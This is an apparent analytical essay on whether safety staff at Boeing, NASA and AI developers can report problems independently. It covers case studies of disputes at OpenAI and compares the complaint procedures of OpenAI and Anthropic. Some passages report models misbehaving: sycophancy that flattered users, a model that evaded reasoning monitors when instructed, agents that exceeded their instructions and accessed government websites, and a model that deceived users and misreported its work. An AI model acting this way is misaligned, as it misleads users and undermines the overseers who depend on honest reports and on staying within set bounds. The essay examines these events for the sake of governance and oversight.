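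After two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, Congress passed a law in 2020 that ordered an expert panel to review the arrangement, as Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing's Safety Culture* (2024) explains. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews. Its findings appeared in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel didn't investigate the crashes, so its report is not evidence that the reporting line caused them.

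In 2021, before the panel started work, Boeing had separated the management of these employees from its design engineers and business units. The panel judged that this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But retaliation was still possible, especially through salaries and the rankings that decide whom the company furloughs first. Some employees reported that their leaders treated them differently after they raised concerns, or that they received new assignments they hadn't asked for.

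For some of the engineers, the change existed only "on paper", because they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The procedures the panel reviewed also still described the old structure. Every year Boeing audited how well each engineer had carried out the FAA's work, and the engineer's company supervisor, who had authority over pay and career, took part. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by moving its evaluators to a new department and then asking the research leader how well each of them had done.

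The panel also found that separation had some drawbacks. Employees who certified aircraft and colleagues who didn't were sometimes reluctant to discuss compliance with each other, and some people saw heated discussions as interference. In some parts of Boeing, engineers acting for the FAA couldn't exchange information openly during the design phase, which the panel thought might be hampering the work. Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards roughly predicts these problems.

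Boeing employees distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up, the company's reporting system, and mostly preferred to tell their managers about safety concerns. The panel couldn't verify that Boeing systematically recorded and resolved the concerns raised with managers. An employee can therefore prefer to report to a manager she fears. Rules that give evaluators at AI developers another reporting channel may not change whom they tell first.

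FAA staff described cases in which FAA managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the certifying employees and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either group. The FAA team's reporting line was about as separate as possible, because the team worked for a different organisation from the one it checked, but its own superiors could still ignore it.

The interviews are good evidence of how retaliation could happen, but they don't show how often it did. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed staff before the interviews, which may have made those interviewed more guarded. Boeing also gave the panel no measurements of whether its reforms were working. In September 2024, the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations and said it was tracking their completion, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations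 (ODA)* (2024).

### A precisely worded rule

NASA's 1986 office and Boeing's 2021 reorganisation both changed the organisation chart more than they changed who had power over safety staff. Criterion I of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, a US nuclear regulation, defines independence by what it has to achieve. It covers people who check that others have done safety-related work correctly. NRC (2009), a Nuclear Regulatory Commission presentation, includes the text.

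The rule gives these people three tasks: identifying quality problems, starting or recommending solutions, and verifying that the solutions are carried out. They must report to a level of management that gives them enough authority and freedom to do all three, "including sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

That last phrase is useful because it names the pressures that matter, cost and schedule, while a vaguer rule might ask only for "objectivity". It applies only when one of them conflicts with safety, so quality staff can still share the company's other goals. Quality staff must also be free to verify solutions, so their job continues after they submit a report.

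A version of this rule for AI developers could require evaluators to report to someone sufficiently independent of release dates and computing budgets when these conflict with safety. OpenAI's arrangement of August 2026 probably would not pass, because its evaluators report up to Mark Chen, who is also responsible for finishing models. But the company could dispute this, because the rule does not define "sufficiently". Boeing's experience suggests adding a list of powers that people whose work is being evaluated must not hold over evaluators, such as setting their pay, ranking them for layoffs, changing their assignments and contributing to their appraisals.

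The nuclear wording was still in force in late August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US regulations. But in 2026 the NRC proposed letting nuclear companies choose a different, internationally aligned quality standard. The proposal is part of a much larger revision of NRC rules, which a May 2025 presidential order required the agency to finish within 18 months.

### Why accident reports can mislead

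Investigators usually arrive after a disaster, so they can't easily tell how much a reporting line contributed to it. Suppose that safety staff answer to production managers at 80 out of 100 companies, and that 5% of companies have a serious accident whatever their reporting lines. An investigator who visited only the five companies with accidents would typically find safety staff under production managers at four of them, even though this made no difference. To learn whether the reporting line matters, the investigator would also have to visit the 95 companies without an accident.

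NASA's space shuttle made 87 successful flights between the loss of Challenger and the loss of Columbia, and throughout that time its safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding. This dependence may have made each flight more dangerous, but it didn't make an accident likely on any particular flight.

A good safety record after a reform is also weak evidence that the reform worked. Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large* counts two fatal accidents in 113 flights up to and including Columbia's last. The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, with no fatal accidents. Even if the reforms had achieved nothing and the risk of a fatal accident had stayed at two in 113, the chance of 22 flights without one would have been about 68%.

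The Columbia Board also looked at organisations with better safety records. The Navy had run nuclear reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. The Aerospace Corporation independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Launches it worked on failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. But the Board chose these organisations because they were successful, and they differed from NASA in more than their reporting lines. For instance, the Navy's submarine safety programme was relatively protected from budget pressure, and its nuclear programme trained people relentlessly. A Navy-style reporting line might achieve much less without the same budget protection and training.

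Hindsight is a further difficulty. Once investigators know that an O-ring failed, they can pick out the O-ring data from thousands of other worrying items. The safety staff had to do this without knowing which part would fail. Investigators may also give too much weight to a safety officer's silence, since safety officers are presumably also silent before most launches that go well.

Hindsight can't explain all of the criticism of NASA, however. Before Columbia was lost, the General Accounting Office in 1990, the review team in 1999 and a task force in 2002 each concluded that NASA's safety organisation wasn't independent enough. The task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed for a launch, so that it could stop any flight. These reviewers looked only at NASA, so they couldn't compare it with similar organisations that had stayed safe, but they found the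 same weakness as the accident investigators without having an accident to explain.

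## Cases at AI developers where safety staff objected

Outsiders know much less about disputes inside AI developers than about those at NASA and Boeing. The evidence comes mostly from messages employees showed to reporters, testimony in a lawsuit, and accounts from former employees. Nearly all of it concerns OpenAI. In several of these cases, senior leaders heard the objection and went ahead anyway, so having safety staff report to a different manager might not have changed the decision.

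### Models that skipped the joint safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve powerful models before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in a version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and reporters asked questions, according to a letter to Sam Altman from Senator Warren's office (2024).

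Since Microsoft's admission, people have disagreed about how much the missing approval mattered. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She considered the launch in India a sign that OpenAI wasn't upholding its safety processes, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she also agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the Indian test as one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to briefly fire Altman in 2023.

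The reporting line of OpenAI's safety staff explains little here, because Microsoft ran the search engine. Even with a fully independent manager, they could not have stopped another company from deploying the model.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath that Sam Altman had falsely told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the joint board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Musk's lawyer Steven Molo put what seems to be the same accusation, about GPT-4 Turbo, to an expert on nonprofit boards, who answered that a board can't accept such conduct. The expert was assuming that Molo's facts were true, as Piedmont Exedra explained, so his answer is not evidence that they were.

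Murati's statement is stronger evidence because she took part in the conversation she described. She has since founded a competing company, which gives her a possible motive, but her testimony didn't simply help Musk. She also recalled him "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor. That may well be why Musk sued, but it isn't a response to what Murati said about the legal department.

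If she is right, the person who wanted the release also decided whether the review was necessary, so the problem arose before any evaluator had a result to report. OpenAI's current framework partly addresses this by having the Safety Advisory Group decide whether an ambiguous case needs review.

### A week to test GPT-4o

Two months after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, The Washington Post reported that the Preparedness team had to fit its tests into about a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the team conceded that this wasn't the best way to do it. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The short timetable is therefore fairly well established, but whether the tests were still good enough is disputed.

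The letter from Senator Warren's office also cites two other former employees, but neither adds much about these particular tests. Jan Leike, who had led longer-term research on the Superalignment team, resigned days after the launch. He was describing the company's priorities when he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The other former employee described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates, which sounds like a complaint about several products.

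Aleksander Mądry led the Preparedness team at the time and reported to managers in research, but the pressure on the team came from the launch date. An evaluator paid by the board would have had the same seven days, unless the board had also given her the power to move the date. Control over the schedule can therefore matter more than control over pay.

This case is a weaker example of harm because neither the newspaper nor the senator's office identified a dangerous ability that the team had missed. A week might be enough for automated tests on a model that isn't much more capable than the last one, though no one could have been sure of that beforehand.

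### Testers who thought that a model felt wrong

The update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and so had an A/B test, in which the company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their impression. The company decided that the favourable signals from users outweighed the testers' impression, and later called this the wrong decision.

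OpenAI then said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even if user metrics were good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try updates early, and add sycophancy to its tests.

Nobody seems to have suppressed the testers' concerns in this case. The decision-makers heard them but gave more weight to the A/B test results. OpenAI's account doesn't identify who made the choice or who managed the testers, so it is unclear whether the reporting line influenced the result. The case does show that decision-makers can favour a measurement of something the business wants over testers' judgement. Users who enjoy flattery give it good ratings, so the A/B test partly counted the fault as a success.

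"Slightly off" is a vague warning, even though the testers look obviously right in hindsight. If they felt that way about one update in three, and most of those updates turned out fine, a company that stopped each time would hold back many sound updates. A record of how often the testers' doubts had proved correct would help decision-makers know when to take them seriously.

### Emails about monitoring

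The clearest case of release dates overriding a safety concern occurred at OpenAI, in the months before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two employees warned top executives by email that the company wasn't appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times.

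Reporters saw the messages, so the warning and the reply are well documented. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. OpenAI's response is available in an automatically generated summary of the same article in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). According to the summary, the company said it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems that people report.

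The monitoring that OpenAI made compulsory after the attack suggests that the two employees had identified a real weakness, although more monitoring in the spring might not have prevented the attack. Their concern also reached top executives, who had the authority to act on it and didn't. The same executives would have made the final decision under almost any reporting line inside management.

The emails fit a longer pattern. Five people told Reuters that some employees had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in The Indian Express). Some of those employees came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme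 is working.

One detail in that report complicates the case against product executives. In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of the sources. A separate security team could have asked for those engineers for years without getting them. Product leaders can fix some problems faster than anyone else when they want to, but they seem to have wanted to fix this one only after the attack.

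### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Some of the employees who objected later lost their jobs, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team. In 2023, he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", in which he worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Later that year, an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, and Aschenbrenner sent the memo to some board members. OpenAI maintains that the hacker reached only Slack channels that the whole company could read.

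OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed this, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said OpenAI had formally warned him for taking a memo about its security to the board, and had told him when it fired him that the memo was a major reason. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, led to his dismissal.

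Both sides agree that he wrote the memo, that board members received it and that he shared a document with outsiders. They disagree about whether the document was sensitive and how much the memo influenced the company's decision. The two explanations could both be partly true, since a company that already regards someone as a nuisance may punish a small breach it would forgive from another employee.

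If his account is right, the reporting line mattered. He had gone over his managers' heads to the board, the only body above the chief executive, but management still controlled his job. A board that wants to hear from employees also has to protect them afterward. Later security failures at OpenAI make his memo look more perceptive, but they are irrelevant to why the company fired him.

### Attaullah Baig's suit against Meta

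Attaullah Baig ran security at WhatsApp, which Meta owns. His case concerns a messaging service's security rather than AI testing, but it is relevant because he worked for a large AI developer and objected to something his own managers were responsible for. In a federal lawsuit filed in September 2025, he alleges that about 1,500 engineers could reach users' data without proper controls and that Meta did too little about hackers taking over accounts. He says he warned his superiors repeatedly and eventually wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. According to the suit, his managers responded with bad performance reviews, and Meta fired him in February 2025.

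Meta denies retaliating. It says that it dismissed him for poor performance, that his claims are distorted, and that the US workplace safety regulator had already rejected his retaliation complaint.

Baig's allegations are one side's case in a lawsuit, but the dispute shows a problem that any similar case would have. Meta's main evidence of poor performance would be appraisals by the managers he had complained about, who could have given him bad reviews either because his work was bad or because they were retaliating. A court could give more weight to an appraisal by someone with no stake in the complaint, which would help an innocent employer almost as much as a mistreated employee.

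### Three researchers and an outside evaluator

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who were all on its safety staff. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough.

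None of them was trying to stop a particular release. Korbak had objected internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Balesni was trying to get companies to agree not to build models whose written reasoning humans can't follow. Wang wanted the whole industry to slow down.

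The immediate cause of the dismissals was a suspected leak. On 1 September, The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's model Astra that reportedly made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began an investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had hired to help with its own investigation. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

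OpenAI and the three researchers give very different reasons for the firings. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. They also wrote that the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI told the broadcaster NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a reprint of NPR's report.

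In their letter to OpenAI, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of the leak and pointed out that the article had damaged their efforts. Greenblatt also denies leaking anything. Korbak says he never received a reason in writing, and that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang was told that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had been given the access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and had reported the one sensitive message she opened by accident. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem, so it is unclear what the problem was.

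The reporting line may explain Korbak's dismissal. He had disagreed with Glaese about METR's access, and the head of safety, who reports to Glaese, told him he was dismissed. But the company's security staff ran the investigation, and no public evidence shows that Glaese requested the investigation or chose its outcome. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to punish anyone it believed had exposed the design of its best model. It doesn't fire everyone who speaks up, since 394 of its employees signed the petition for a slower pace that Wang had helped inspire.

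The firings could discourage other staff even if OpenAI was right. The researchers say that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. This evidence is second-hand and comes from people with a stake in the dispute, but it is believable. An employee who knows that three people lost their jobs over contact with outsiders, but not which contact was forbidden, will probably avoid all of it. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules on outside contact, which would be easy for the company to provide.

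They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but in November the company signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. The commentator thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

### How far to trust these accounts

Former employees can reveal things that nobody else will, but they may be angry or want to protect their reputations, and they often saw only part of a decision. Companies also have reasons to stay silent. OpenAI, for example, generally keeps individual employment matters private, so outsiders can't tell whether it is withholding evidence that would prove its case or has none.

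The silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is particularly hard to interpret, because until then the company's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised it. Someone who left quietly in 2023 may have been content or may have feared losing those shares. OpenAI has since dropped the terms.

Repeated coverage can make a story look better supported than it is, because several articles may rely on the same sources. Business Standard and The Straits Times published the same New York Times article about the ignored emails, and several outlets retold The Wall Street Journal's account of the Signal chats. Sworn testimony is stronger evidence because a witness risks prosecution for lying and the other side can question her, though the lawyers still choose which subjects come up.

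Press reports also cover some kinds of failure more than others. Suppose that, of every 100 concerns, managers quietly suppress 30 and executives reject another 10. Reporters might hear about half of the rejections, which leave emails and angry witnesses, but only a tenth of the suppressed concerns. They would then report five rejections and three suppressions, although suppression was three times as common. So these cases don't show that concerns at AI developers usually reach executives. Journalists would find almost no evidence of an evaluator dropping a worrying result after her manager spoke to her, or of a manager listening to a concern and fixing the problem.

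### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). By then the safety teams had worked under a research vice president for two months. Critics had predicted that this arrangement would leave safety staff less able to block a product.

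Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for accurately telling them what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, with "higher levels of deception", PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reported. It was better at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*.

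The cancellation came at a bad time for OpenAI, because Anthropic released a new model the same day and OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin. On the face of it, staff in the research organisation found a problem, reported it and got a launch cancelled.

But OpenAI was under heavy pressure. A few days earlier it had paused training of its most advanced models and disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites. Altman had publicly called for the industry to slow down. Siasat's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model* noted that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and the Senate planned a hearing on rogue AI agents for the same week. Another incident would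 have been far more damaging in October than in March.

The internal tests and the outside pressure can both have been necessary. Suppose that a company releases a model if

B > p × L

where B is what it gains from the release, p is the chance of a serious incident and L is what the incident would cost the company. Bad test results raise the company's estimate of p, and public anger raises L. For illustration, let B be 1, let p be 10% after reassuring tests and 20% after worrying ones, and let L be 4 before the summer's incidents and 8 after them.

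| Expected cost of an incident (p × L) | Reassuring tests | Worrying tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the summer | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| After the summer | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The expected cost exceeds the gain only when the test results are worrying and the public is angry. With these numbers, stopping the release required both the safety staff and public pressure.

OpenAI's release of the original GPT-6 Astra at the start of September is a useful comparison because it also followed the Hugging Face attack. Worryingly, that model could evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning when testers instructed it to try, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. But it was less likely than the previous model to violate safety and security restrictions overall, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse. The test results therefore probably influenced both decisions, since OpenAI released the model that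 had improved and held back the one that had declined. The comparison is imperfect because the pressure also grew during September.

GPT-6.1 Astra was also relatively easy to give up because OpenAI was already selling its predecessor, which was nearly as capable. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so research and product leaders would have had their own reasons to want those faults fixed. They would have much less reason to welcome a delay over, for example, a small chance that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, a risk few customers would notice.

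OpenAI hasn't disclosed who proposed the cancellation or whether anyone senior argued against it. Under its framework, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated, and Jain's statement doesn't show that safety staff overruled anybody. The episode is good evidence that staff who report to research leaders can get them to act on a bad result when the leaders have their own reasons to listen, but weak evidence that staff could stop a release the leaders wanted.

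The ignored emails about monitoring suggest that outside pressure mattered a great deal. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's executives answered a safety concern by pointing to the release schedule, but by late September they were giving up a release because of a safety concern. In between, the company put its safety teams under research, which might have helped a little by bringing them closer to the models. It also suffered a public disaster, which OpenAI gives as the reason it paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer. The disaster is the more likely explanation for most of the change.

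## What written procedures and the law provide when the person handling a report is implicated

The two OpenAI employees who warned about weak monitoring in 2026 emailed the executives who were pressing to release models on time. OpenAI and Anthropic have written procedures for taking a complaint to somebody else. These look reasonably sound when the complaint is about a line manager, but they get vaguer as the accused becomes more senior. Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) settles who would investigate the chief executive.

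A week before a launch, the evaluator in the earlier example repeated a worrying hacking test forty times. Suppose somebody has had those runs deleted from her report. That person could be her line manager, the company's most senior safety official or its chief executive. At OpenAI she would use the *Raising Concerns Policy*, which OpenAI (2026) adopted on 12 January and was still using in July. At Anthropic she would use a policy on reporting breaches of the RSP. Anthropic issued that policy to staff in February and published it on 24 March. The RSP also contains rules on reporting.

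| Who had the runs deleted | Who receives the report | Who investigates | Who settles the outcome | When the board hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: line manager | Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or an anonymous line | A team checked for conflicts of interest | The investigator and "the appropriate manager", probably the accused's superior | OpenAI may notify the Audit Committee, depending on how serious the case is |
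| OpenAI: head of safety | The same | The same | The investigator and probably the vice president of research and safety | The same |
| OpenAI: chief executive | The same | The same, though these teams probably work under him | Not stated | The same |
| Anthropic: line manager | The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) by default, or another executive | Not stated in the RSP | Not stated in the RSP | Every quarter, or promptly if Anthropic substantiates a material safety risk |
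| Anthropic: RSO | Another senior leader, with at least one board member among the recipients | Not stated in the RSP | Not stated in the RSP | One director hears at the start |
| Anthropic: chief executive | The RSO by default, or another executive | Not stated in the RSP | Not stated in the RSP | Every quarter, or promptly if Anthropic substantiates a material safety risk |

The OpenAI rows assume that the company treats the deletion as misconduct. It has a separate, looser procedure for safety concerns.

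### Misconduct or a safety concern

OpenAI defines misconduct as breaking a law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work. Misconduct includes intentional violations of its policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI. It defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm someone. Its examples include noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework and gaps in its launch processes.

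Whether the deletion was misconduct therefore depends largely on the manager's intent. If he wanted to hide the result, it was misconduct, but if he believed the runs were faulty, the evaluator's report is a safety concern instead. She can hardly know his intent before an investigation, and OpenAI promises a formal investigation only for misconduct. OpenAI doesn't specify who decides which category a report belongs in. Compliance probably does, since it tracks reported concerns and manages the anonymous Integrity Line. A cautious employee would describe the deletion as both misconduct and a safety concern.

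### What OpenAI's conflict check covers

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It then assigns the report to a team "after confirming no conflicts of interest exist". The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a rule. After discussing the findings with colleagues such as HR staff, the investigator reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". OpenAI promises the employee an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances.

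OpenAI checks investigators for conflicts of interest when it assigns a case, but doesn't mention a check on the manager who later agrees the outcome. Leaving the manager out makes sense in a harassment case, because the accused's superior has the authority to discipline him and gains nothing from the harassment. But if the report concerns the safety of a launch, the superior may well gain from the launch going ahead on time. OpenAI also doesn't define "alignment", which could mean anything from telling the manager the outcome to letting her veto it.

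If the head of safety had the runs deleted, the appropriate manager would presumably be the vice president of research and safety, who also oversees people who build models. Even if the investigators established exactly what happened, the vice president could still prefer to treat it as an error of judgement.

A chief executive answers only to the board. If a report is about him, a strict reading of the conflict check might rule out every team inside the company, since all of them probably work for executives who report to him. OpenAI could then hire an outside law firm or hand the case to the board's Audit Committee, but it doesn't commit to either. It says only that it "may" notify the committee, depending on the seriousness of the allegations. In its earlier policy, OpenAI (2024) described a process for escalating certain categories of concern "directly to the Audit Committee". That process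 may still exist, but an employee can't tell from the current policy whether her report would trigger it.

The 2024 policy also banned staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report, but the 2026 policy does not. OpenAI now says that it can't use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify anyone. This helps protect against a technical search, but not against a manager who can guess which of a few testers complained.

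### Who the experts work for

At OpenAI, Compliance reviews safety concerns with "relevant subject matter experts" to determine whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with sufficient information. It can conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that the appropriate people are already handling, or escalate the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI states that none of this is a formal investigation. The procedure has no stated conflict-of-interest check and no deadline.

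OpenAI's reason for the informality is that safety questions take a lot of context to understand, so colleagues can usually resolve them best in the course of their work. This reasoning has some merit, because people at an AI developer often disagree about safety and might do so less openly if each argument could turn into an investigation of a colleague. The procedure is also better than the 2024 policy it replaced, under which OpenAI referred concerns about its research plans and launches to the teams responsible for them. Compliance now looks at those concerns too.

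Compliance staff probably couldn't judge whether forty runs of a hacking test were faulty, so the result would depend heavily on the experts they consulted. At OpenAI, many of the people who know most about cybersecurity evaluations are likely to work under the research leader for cybersecurity, who reports to the head of safety. Compliance could ask someone from another team if the complaint is about a line manager, but if it is about the head of safety, the expert may be judging someone she ultimately reports to. Any employee would have that problem with a complaint about the chief executive.

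OpenAI doesn't specify who chooses the experts or whom they report to. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether they come from inside the company.

A company can avoid the problem by letting the people who handle reports hire outside experts. In Future of Life Institute's mid-2025 survey of AI developers, *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said its whistleblowing staff could hire such experts without approval and investigate senior management on their own initiative. Another said its staff needed management's approval before investigating any whistleblower's report. At least two companies gave the first answer in the institute's later survey, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The companies were describing their own practices, but their answers show that some developers consider this degree of independence workable.

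OpenAI's review is well suited to cases where a result was hidden. If the people who approved the launch never saw the forty runs, they lacked sufficient information, and Compliance would have good grounds to escalate. The review is much less useful if the chief executive saw all the runs and released the model anyway. He is the right decision-maker under the Preparedness Framework and he had the information, so Compliance could reasonably close the case. It could also have closed the 2026 warning about monitoring, because the top executives had read and answered the emails. An employee who thinks a well-informed decision was reckless depends on Compliance choosing to send her concern to the SSC.

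### Anthropic's changing rule about the RSO

Anthropic's reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. Other kinds of misconduct fall under policies that the company had not made public by December 2025, according to AIWI. By default, reports go to the RSO, who was still Jared Kaplan in December 2025. The RSO also approves the decisions that staff are likely to question in a report, so it matters who receives complaints about him, and Anthropic has changed the recipient several times.

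| Date | Document | Usual recipient | Recipient of a report about the RSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | RSP, version 2.2 | The RSO | A mechanism for escalating it to one or more board members |
| December 2025 | Reporting policy | The RSO | The president |
| February 2026 | RSP, version 3.0 | A choice that includes the RSO and an executive who doesn't report to him | At least one board member among the recipients |
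| February 2026 | Revised reporting policy | The RSO by default | Another senior leader |
| July 2026 | RSP, version 3.4 | As in version 3.0 | As in version 3.0 |

In version 2.2, Anthropic promised employees a route to "members of the Board", but the policy it published seven months later named the president, Daniela Amodei. The two are compatible because she is also a director. However, she is a senior executive and the chief executive's sister, so the route was less independent than an employee might have expected from the earlier wording.

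Anthropic's clause in version 3.0 is somewhat stronger because it requires a director to be among the recipients from the start. An escalation mechanism could have let someone else decide first whether to pass the report on. But an executive who sits on the board would still satisfy the clause, and could also be the "senior leader" in the reporting policy. Anthropic could close this gap by specifying a director from outside management and stating that the RSO will not see the report.

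The RSO is usually a sensible person to receive a complaint about a line manager, because he outranks the manager and is responsible for the policy the manager may have broken. He is a less obvious choice if he has already approved the report that omits the runs, since a finding against the manager would also show that he had missed something. The evaluator can then go to the executive who doesn't report to him, an option Anthropic added to the RSP in February 2026. But Anthropic leaves the choice of recipient to the employee, so she has to realise that she needs this option.

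The RSP has no special rule for complaints about the chief executive. An employee can take one to the RSO or to another executive, who presumably works for the chief executive. The chief executive and the RSO approve Risk Reports together, so a complaint about the chief executive's handling of a report will often concern a decision that the RSO also made.

Anthropic does better than OpenAI at informing its board. Under version 2.2, the RSO himself updated the directors, and only on substantial cases and overall trends. Since February 2026 the company has promised quarterly updates on all reports of potential breaches, whether or not it substantiates them. In principle, then, no executive can keep a complaint from the directors by deciding that it has no merit. But the chief executive is also a director, and version 3.4 of the policy, the most recent, doesn't exclude him from these updates,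 so he could learn about a complaint against him at the same meeting as the other directors, who should judge it.

The policy's narrow scope may be a bigger problem than any of these routes. An evaluator who thinks that the RSP permits a dangerous release has no breach to report. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised separate ways for staff to raise any issue related to the policy, including "the overall risk levels of our models". The governance rules in later versions do not include this promise. The revised reporting policy lets employees make informal inquiries, but these also concern potential violations. Staff can presumably still object in meetings and internal chats, but they have no written procedure to rely on there. OpenAI's broader category of safety concerns would cover this evaluator's objection, but she would get only the informal review.

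### Complaints about retaliation

Someone who reports a colleague may later have to make a second complaint, about retaliation. At Anthropic, employees take retaliation complaints to their manager or to a People Partner, an HR contact. If the manager is the one retaliating, that leaves only the People Partner, and HR staff in that kind of role often help managers with appraisals. So although Anthropic directs the original report around the RSO, it sends the retaliation complaint to the people who handle ordinary personnel matters.

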